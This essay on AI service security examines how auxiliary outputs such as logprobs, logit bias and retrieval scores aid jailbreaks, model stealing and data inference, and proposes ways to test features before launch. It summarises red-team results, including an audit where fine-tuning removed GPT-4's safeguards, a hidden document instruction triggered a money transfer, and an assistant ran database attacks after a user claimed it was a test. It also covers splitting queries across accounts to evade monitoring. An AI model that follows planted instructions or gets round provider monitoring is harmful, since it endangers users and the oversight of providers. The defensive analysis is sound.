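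Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected that rounding the scores would fail too, though they didn't test it. The defenses that worked changed how the classifier learned so that it memorized less, but they also made it less accurate.

### When extra queries matter

Hiding scores can still be worthwhile if it only slows attacks. Few security measures make an attack impossible, and one that makes it take ten times longer is useful if somebody is counting the queries. Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers needed about a hundred queries with token probabilities and about a thousand without. If a provider suspended any account that sent 300 suspicious requests, the attacker with probabilities would finish on one account, while the other would need four. Each suspension would give the provider another chance to link the accounts.

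The argument is strongest for attacks that already need many queries. Carlini and colleagues' attack on babbage took up to 40 million queries, and a provider that multiplies this by 15 has probably stopped it. A query limit can't do much about a jailbreak that works after five or 80 queries, because honest customers send that many in a morning.

Limits on particular features are also harder to design than they look. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of logit-bias queries per prompt, at a level too low for an attacker to measure the model's hidden size. The provider couldn't base the cap on the hidden size, because the cap would then reveal it. The provider would also have to record everyone's queries and pool them to catch attackers with several accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

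Providers could instead look for the pattern of a search. Random search sends hundreds of prompts that differ by only a few tokens, so a provider could keep a compact fingerprint of each recent prompt and count close matches. Comparison attacks might be even easier to spot, since each request contains two nearly identical texts. But legitimate users also send long chains of similar prompts, such as a shop running the same instructions over 10,000 customer reviews or a developer testing small changes to a prompt. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often beaten detectors of this kind, such as those designed to catch model stealing.

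The provider also has to know which queries come from the same user. All the airline's passengers reach OpenAI through the airline's account, so an attacker's 300 queries can be hard to spot among thousands of questions about baggage. OpenAI asks developers who use GPT-5.6 in products for individual users to send a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each user. The identifier could let a provider notice one passenger's search without learning the passenger's name, but not if the passenger keeps opening new accounts with the airline.

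### What honest users lose

A developer who sorts support messages into categories may want to accept the model's choice when its probability is high and send the rest to a person. This works if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning the model is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who could no longer get logprobs asked for another way to score confidence.

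The alternatives are worse for developers. If they ask the model for a number, it may give a few stock answers, as Zhang and colleagues found. Running each message 20 times and counting the answers costs 20 times as much, and the standard error is still about 9 percentage points when the true rate is 80%. Developers have to pay for the repetition on every message, while attackers can often afford it because they need only one successful prompt.

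Partial support for logprobs also causes problems. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the developer who wanted logprobs for classification turned on the setting that forces answers into a fixed format, a natural choice for that task, and got an empty list. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that some models returned the logprob of the chosen token but gave a server error when they requested two or more alternatives. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had restricted the feature or broken it.

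Removing retrieval scores would also make debugging harder. If the airline's assistant gets a refund question wrong, its developers need to know whether the refund rules narrowly missed the top results or scored close to zero. A narrow miss may only require passing more results to the model, while a score near zero suggests that the file is missing or badly split.

Customers can also use these outputs to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the pattern in a model's logits works as a signature. In their test, an output from one saved version of an open model matched that version's signature but not those of other versions from the same training run. A customer who measured the signature regularly could notice if the provider replaced the model without saying so. If the logits changed but the signature didn't, the provider might have changed a hidden instruction or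 retrained only part of the model.

A single response may be enough for a simpler check, such as identifying which number format a model uses for its logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, did this with 20 logprobs and found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o a 16-bit format. A customer could use this to see whether a provider had switched to a less precise format. Rounding the logprobs to two decimal places would probably prevent the check.

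Finlayson and colleagues think these checks are worth more than the secrets they expose, and suggest that providers might treat the leak as a feature. This is persuasive for the hidden size, since nobody has shown that knowing it does much harm. It is less persuasive for logprobs in general, because attackers can use the same numbers that identify a model to guide jailbreaks.

Safety auditors need exact numbers just as attackers do. Two versions of a model may both refuse a harmful request in every test, even though one gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.0000001. With logprobs, an auditor can see that the first is much closer to complying.

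### Different access for different customers

Honest users need different amounts of detail, so a provider can offer different settings to different customers. It could give ordinary customers probabilities rounded to two decimal places, which is enough for sorting messages, and give exact logprobs to auditors and established companies that identify themselves and agree to monitoring. An attacker who has to use a real name takes a bigger risk than one with a free account.

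Quotas could achieve some of the same results without background checks. If every customer could request ten exact responses a day, anyone could run the number-format check, which needs only one. A random search of 200 steps would take 20 days on one account. Measuring a model's full signature takes far more queries, so an auditor would still need special permission.

Trusted access fails if a trusted customer is an attacker, resells the access or has a password stolen. An attack developed on one provider's model may also work on another's. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a suffix found with GPT-4's logprobs to jailbreak some Claude models. Small developers may also struggle to qualify for trusted access, even though they are the least able to pay to run every message 20 times.

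The arrangement also lets a provider choose who audits it and influence what they publish. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack its models and confirmed their results, which made the study more reliable. It also asked them to withhold the hidden sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. That request was reasonable for a trade secret, but an auditor who found an undisclosed change to a model would need to be free to report it.

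## How should a feature be tested before it is offered?

Google changed its fine-tuning service only after outside researchers had shown how to use the loss it reported in an attack, and OpenAI and Google restricted logit bias only after similar reports. By then, customers had built products on these features. A provider that tests a feature before launch can still choose what it returns, and how precisely, without breaking customers' software.

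### An early audit

In *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tested three functions that OpenAI had recently added to its GPT-4 services: fine-tuning, retrieval from uploaded files, and function calling, which lets a model run parts of a developer's software. For each function, they considered what an attacker might want and tried to get it.

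| Function | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained GPT-4 on 100 harmless examples, then made harmful requests | Harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 71.2%, with some help from the wording of the prompts |
| Fine-tuning | Trained it on hostile answers about Hillary Clinton | 15 such examples were enough to bias its answers about her |
| Fine-tuning | Trained it on 35 coding answers containing a malicious web address | It put the address in two of three new answers |
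| Fine-tuning | Trained it on ten people's email addresses | It gave the correct address for at least 10 of 20 other people |
| Function calling | Asked an assistant about its functions, then told it to run them | It listed them all and ran them with any inputs |
| Retrieval | Hid an instruction in a document | It slanted its summary, and in another test called a function that transfers money |

The first result is the most worrying for honest customers because they could cause the same damage by accident. In another experiment, GPT-4 answered 81% of harmful requests after two rounds of training on harmless data.

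Pelrine and colleagues also trained a model on 15 harmful examples about Clinton mixed into 2,269 harmless ones, according to their technical report, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. The training biased the model on that subject but didn't make it generally willing to help with harmful requests. This result is narrower than their claim that 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards.

The assistant offered little resistance in the function-calling test. It wrote a set of attacks on a database for a user posing as a security tester, then objected that running them could damage real data. When the user replied that this was a test environment, the assistant ran them.

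Some of these tests were tiny. The web-address test used three queries, and the retrieval test used one Wikipedia article. That is enough to prove a weakness exists, but not to estimate how often an attack would work.

OpenAI had already released the features, so the audit came too late to shape the launch. Its percentages are now only of historical interest, because OpenAI has since shut down the Assistants API, which provided the function calling and retrieval, and scheduled GPT-4 and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown in October 2026. But the audit is still a good example of the method. OpenAI had added new ways to use an existing model, and safety tests of the original model couldn't have found the weaknesses these additions introduced.

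### What prompt tests leave out

The usual way to measure a model's safety is to send it harmful requests and grade the answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this test from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points. Three models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, possibly because the jailbreak style triggered refusals.

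Each test in the benchmark is one prompt and one answer, and the model doesn't remember earlier prompts. Maple and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt over several turns, attacks on training, and agents that use tools. They describe these as limits of the current release and plan to extend it.

Suppose two providers serve the same model, but only one returns the logprob of "Sure". A benchmark that grades only the answers would give both services the same score, even though an attacker could run a logprob-guided search against the one that returns the logprob and not against the other.

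The average also understates what a persistent attacker can do. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American nonprofit MITRE's ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who keep revising a prompt until it works. If each of the benchmark's eleven attacks succeeded independently on 18.65% of requests, at least one would succeed on about 90%. Real attacks tend to fail on the same requests, so the true figure is probably lower, but someone who can try all eleven will do better than the average attack.

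A feature test can still borrow the benchmark's design. Maple and colleagues change only the form of the prompt and keep the requests, graders and scoring rules the same. A feature test needs to change only the returned field and keep everything else the same.

### List everything that comes back

The provider can start by listing every field in a response and noting who can see it, how precise it is, and whether an attacker can choose the text it describes. Because documentation can be out of date, testers should read the raw responses, including those that reach the end user's browser.

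Some outputs that an attacker can use aren't fields. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of AI services, lists response time among the things an attacker can observe. It describes a 2024 audit that detected prompt caching at eight of 17 commercial providers. A cache reuses work from earlier requests, so a prompt that begins like an earlier one gets a faster reply. Seven of the eight providers shared the cache among users, which could let one customer test guesses about another's prompt by timing the replies. In another study cited in the review, attackers reconstructed 29% of the encrypted replies from commercial assistants using only packet sizes.

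The list should include controls as well as outputs, because a control can make an output more revealing. Logit bias let attackers learn far more logprobs than the top five, and testing either feature alone would not have revealed this. Zhou and colleagues found no study in their collection that tested how protections in different parts of a service work together.

### Choose a goal and a capable attacker

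A score can be valuable for one attack and useless for another, so testers have to decide what the attacker wants before they choose what to measure. With logprobs, the goal might be a jailbreak, and testers could count the queries before the first success. With retrieval scores, the goal might be to learn whether a certain document is in the database, and testers could measure how reliably the attacker tells stored documents from others. MITRE's *Invert AI Model* describes attackers who use confidence scores to reconstruct a model's training data.

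Testers can run most of these tests without dangerous material. They can put an invented booking code in the system prompt and see how long an attacker takes to extract it. They can write 100 fake letters, upload 50 to the database, and see whether the attacker can work out which 50.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker who has full knowledge of the defense, and reporting how much computing power and how many queries the attack used. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who got past all 12 of the jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Testers who run one old attack without adapting it could be just as wrong about a new feature.

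### Run the same attack with and without the field

The attack should be the same in every run except for the information available to it. Otherwise, as with PAL and TAP, other differences between the attacks could explain the result.

Besides running the attack with the real score and with no score, testers should run it with random numbers in place of the score, as Labunets and colleagues did. Otherwise, they might credit the score with gains that come from trying many strings.

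The attacker without the score should be allowed to look for a substitute, for example by repeating a prompt and counting the answers, or by asking the model to compare two attempts. Real attackers would do this, so a test that forbids it will exaggerate how much hiding the score helps.

If the score doesn't help the attack, the score may be harmless, or the attack may be bad at using feedback. To find out which, testers can run the attack on an open model, where the attack can read exact logprobs. If it doesn't improve there either, the first result is very little evidence that the score is harmless.

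Using the same goals in every condition makes a small test more informative, because some goals are much harder than others. Suppose the testers try 40 goals, and for 30 of them the attack needs fewer queries with the score than without it. If the score made no difference, it would appear to help on 30 or more goals in about one in 900 such tests.

Testers have to include failed attempts in the results. The average number of queries over successful attacks can make a weak attack look fast, because it leaves out every goal on which the attack ran out of queries. The median over all attempts avoids this if more than half succeed. Otherwise, testers can report the share that succeeded within a fixed number of queries. They should also record the cost in money, since an attack that needs more queries can still be cheaper, as PAL was.

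Someone also has to check the grading. Maple and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. An invented booking code avoids this problem because a simple program can check whether the answer contains it.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider plans to return a refusal score from 0 to 1 that shows how close the model came to refusing a request. The airline could use the score to spot honest questions that its assistant nearly turned away, but a jailbreaker could also use it to see whether a new wording had brought the model closer to agreeing.

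The testers run an adaptive attack on 40 goals, with at most 2,000 queries for each. These results are invented:

| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Time at 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 90 | Under 1 day |
| Score rounded to one decimal place | 400 | 4 days |
| "Low", "medium" or "high" | 750 | 7.5 days |
| Random numbers | 900 | 9 days |
| No score | 900 | 9 days |

The exact score makes the attack ten times faster. How much this matters depends on what the provider can do with the extra eight days. If its monitoring usually catches an attacker after about 300 queries, most attackers with the exact score will finish before they are caught, while most of those with the rounded score won't. If monitoring takes 3,000 queries, hiding the score only delays the attack. If it takes 30, the provider can probably return the exact score.

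The nine-day delay also gives less protection than it seems to. If every try without a score has the same chance of success, about 7% of attackers will succeed within their first 100 queries. An attacker without a score could also open nine accounts and send 900 queries in one day, because no try depends on the result of an earlier one. A search guided by a score is harder to divide up, since each step starts from the best prompt so far.

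If monitoring works at 300 queries, the provider might give everyone the rounded score and reserve the exact one for vetted customers. It should first check that one decimal place is enough for the airline's purpose. It should also set its limit before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent months building a feature will be tempted to find any result acceptable.

### Keep a record and test again

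The provider should write down which model it tested, what the service returned, how the attack worked and how many queries the attack was allowed. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a new result comes from a change in the service or a different test.

Models change quickly enough to make old test results unreliable. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, which shuts down on December 11. By November, it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A developer who tested the August recommendation and then followed the November one would be running a model they had never tested. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring most generally available models, but may give only about two weeks for a preview model.

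A test may need to be repeated even if the model stays the same. A researcher may publish a better attack, or the airline may start showing passengers a score that only its staff could see before. Adding a decimal place or a new control can also change the result.

### What the law requires and what guidance suggests

Very little of this is compulsory. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, and the most relevant binding rules are in the EU AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist threats such as data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them adversarially and protect them against cyberattacks. The Act's duties start on different dates.

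An airline's refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but the company that supplies its model may have duties under Article 55. Neither article, as Zhou and colleagues summarize it, sets rules for particular outputs such as logprobs or retrieval scores. Testing a feature with and without a score is a sensible form of adversarial testing, but a provider shouldn't assume it is necessary or sufficient for compliance. China's binding rules for generative AI services focus on content, personal information and the labeling of generated material.

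Other texts address auxiliary outputs more directly, but they are only advice. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, another ATLAS entry, warns that attackers can use outputs such as class scores to find weaknesses and develop attacks. It covers outputs that a system doesn't need in order to function and that end users aren't meant to use. Many of the outputs in this field don't fit that description well, because developers asked for them and build products on them.

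ATLAS also recommends making outputs less detailed. According to *mitre atlas course of action*, a copy of ATLAS's list of defenses kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response center, this can make it harder to extract information about a model and to optimize attacks. PromptRiskDB's *Invert AI Model*, another copy of ATLAS material, lists returning fewer results and lowering numerical precision as ways to reduce detail.

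The most specific advice on logprobs comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends restricting or obscuring logprobs and logit bias, and giving customers only the information they need. The entry is mainly about attackers who run up costs or copy a model, so a reader looking for advice on jailbreaks could easily miss it. OWASP has since revised the 2025 list, and *owasp top 10 llm*, a guide from the security vendor Indusface, reports that this category has moved from tenth place to sixth.

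OWASP's *Input threats* also recommends hiding confidence values, because many attacks rely on detailed output. It makes an exception for attackers who can use the same model or a similar one. That exception covers many of the attacks that use planted passages and tool descriptions, because they were developed on surrogate models.

The American standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Testers can use those categories to describe the attacker they are testing against, but the taxonomy doesn't require testing.

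How many decimal places are safe depends on the score and on how quickly the provider notices an attack, so general advice can't specify a number. Customers who want more than advice can require testing in their contracts.

### Which tests should come first?

The obvious objection is cost. The worked example has five conditions, 40 goals and up to 2,000 queries per goal, so testing a single score could take 400,000 queries. Testing a dozen outputs could take nearly five million, without covering the 66 pairs of outputs that might be dangerous in combination. A large provider could afford some of this testing, but a small company that builds on its service couldn't.

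Some useful tests are much cheaper. Labunets and colleagues' whole study, for example, cost less than $10. A provider can also screen a score before running a full attack by checking whether it separates 20 prompts that are known to work from 20 that narrowly fail, which takes only 40 queries. Scores that separate them well should get a full test first. The provider can test the others later, although they might still help an attacker with a different goal.

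The provider can also rank outputs by exposure. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) presents a tool that does something similar for whole RAG systems. The paper collects 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 defenses from 43 publications. A developer answers six questions about a system, such as who can add documents and whether it is open to the public. Simple rules then remove the risks that don't apply and mark others as less likely or more serious.

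If the airline's assistant handles only text, searches only the airline's own documents, keeps no memory of past conversations, and uses a model in the cloud, 35 of the 41 risks apply under these rules. Four of them are less likely than usual because outsiders can't add documents, and three are more serious because an outside company processes the data. Nouyep and colleagues found that 40 of the 41 applied to a shopping service that searches images and accepts documents from anyone. The tool is therefore more useful for deciding which risks to address first than for ruling risks out.

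The tool has two relevant gaps. None of the six questions covers what the system returns besides its answer, so an assistant that shows passengers exact retrieval scores gets the same profile as one that hides them. The catalog's category for agents that take actions also doesn't contain any attacks yet. A provider using the tool would have to add its own questions about both.

The most useful questions about an auxiliary output are who can get it, who chooses the text it describes and how precise it is. A separate fine-tuning loss for each example is among the riskiest outputs because any customer can write the text and read an exact value for it. An exact retrieval score shown to passengers is also high-risk, since anyone can ask questions and the answers depend on private documents. The risk is much lower for a loss averaged over hundreds of validation examples and for encrypted reasoning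 that the customer can't decrypt.

A ranking like this is limited by which attacks the provider can imagine. Even Carlini and colleagues took about three years to see a use for their own model-stealing attack. To allow for attacks it hasn't imagined, a provider could pick one low-ranked output at random every few months and give it the full test.
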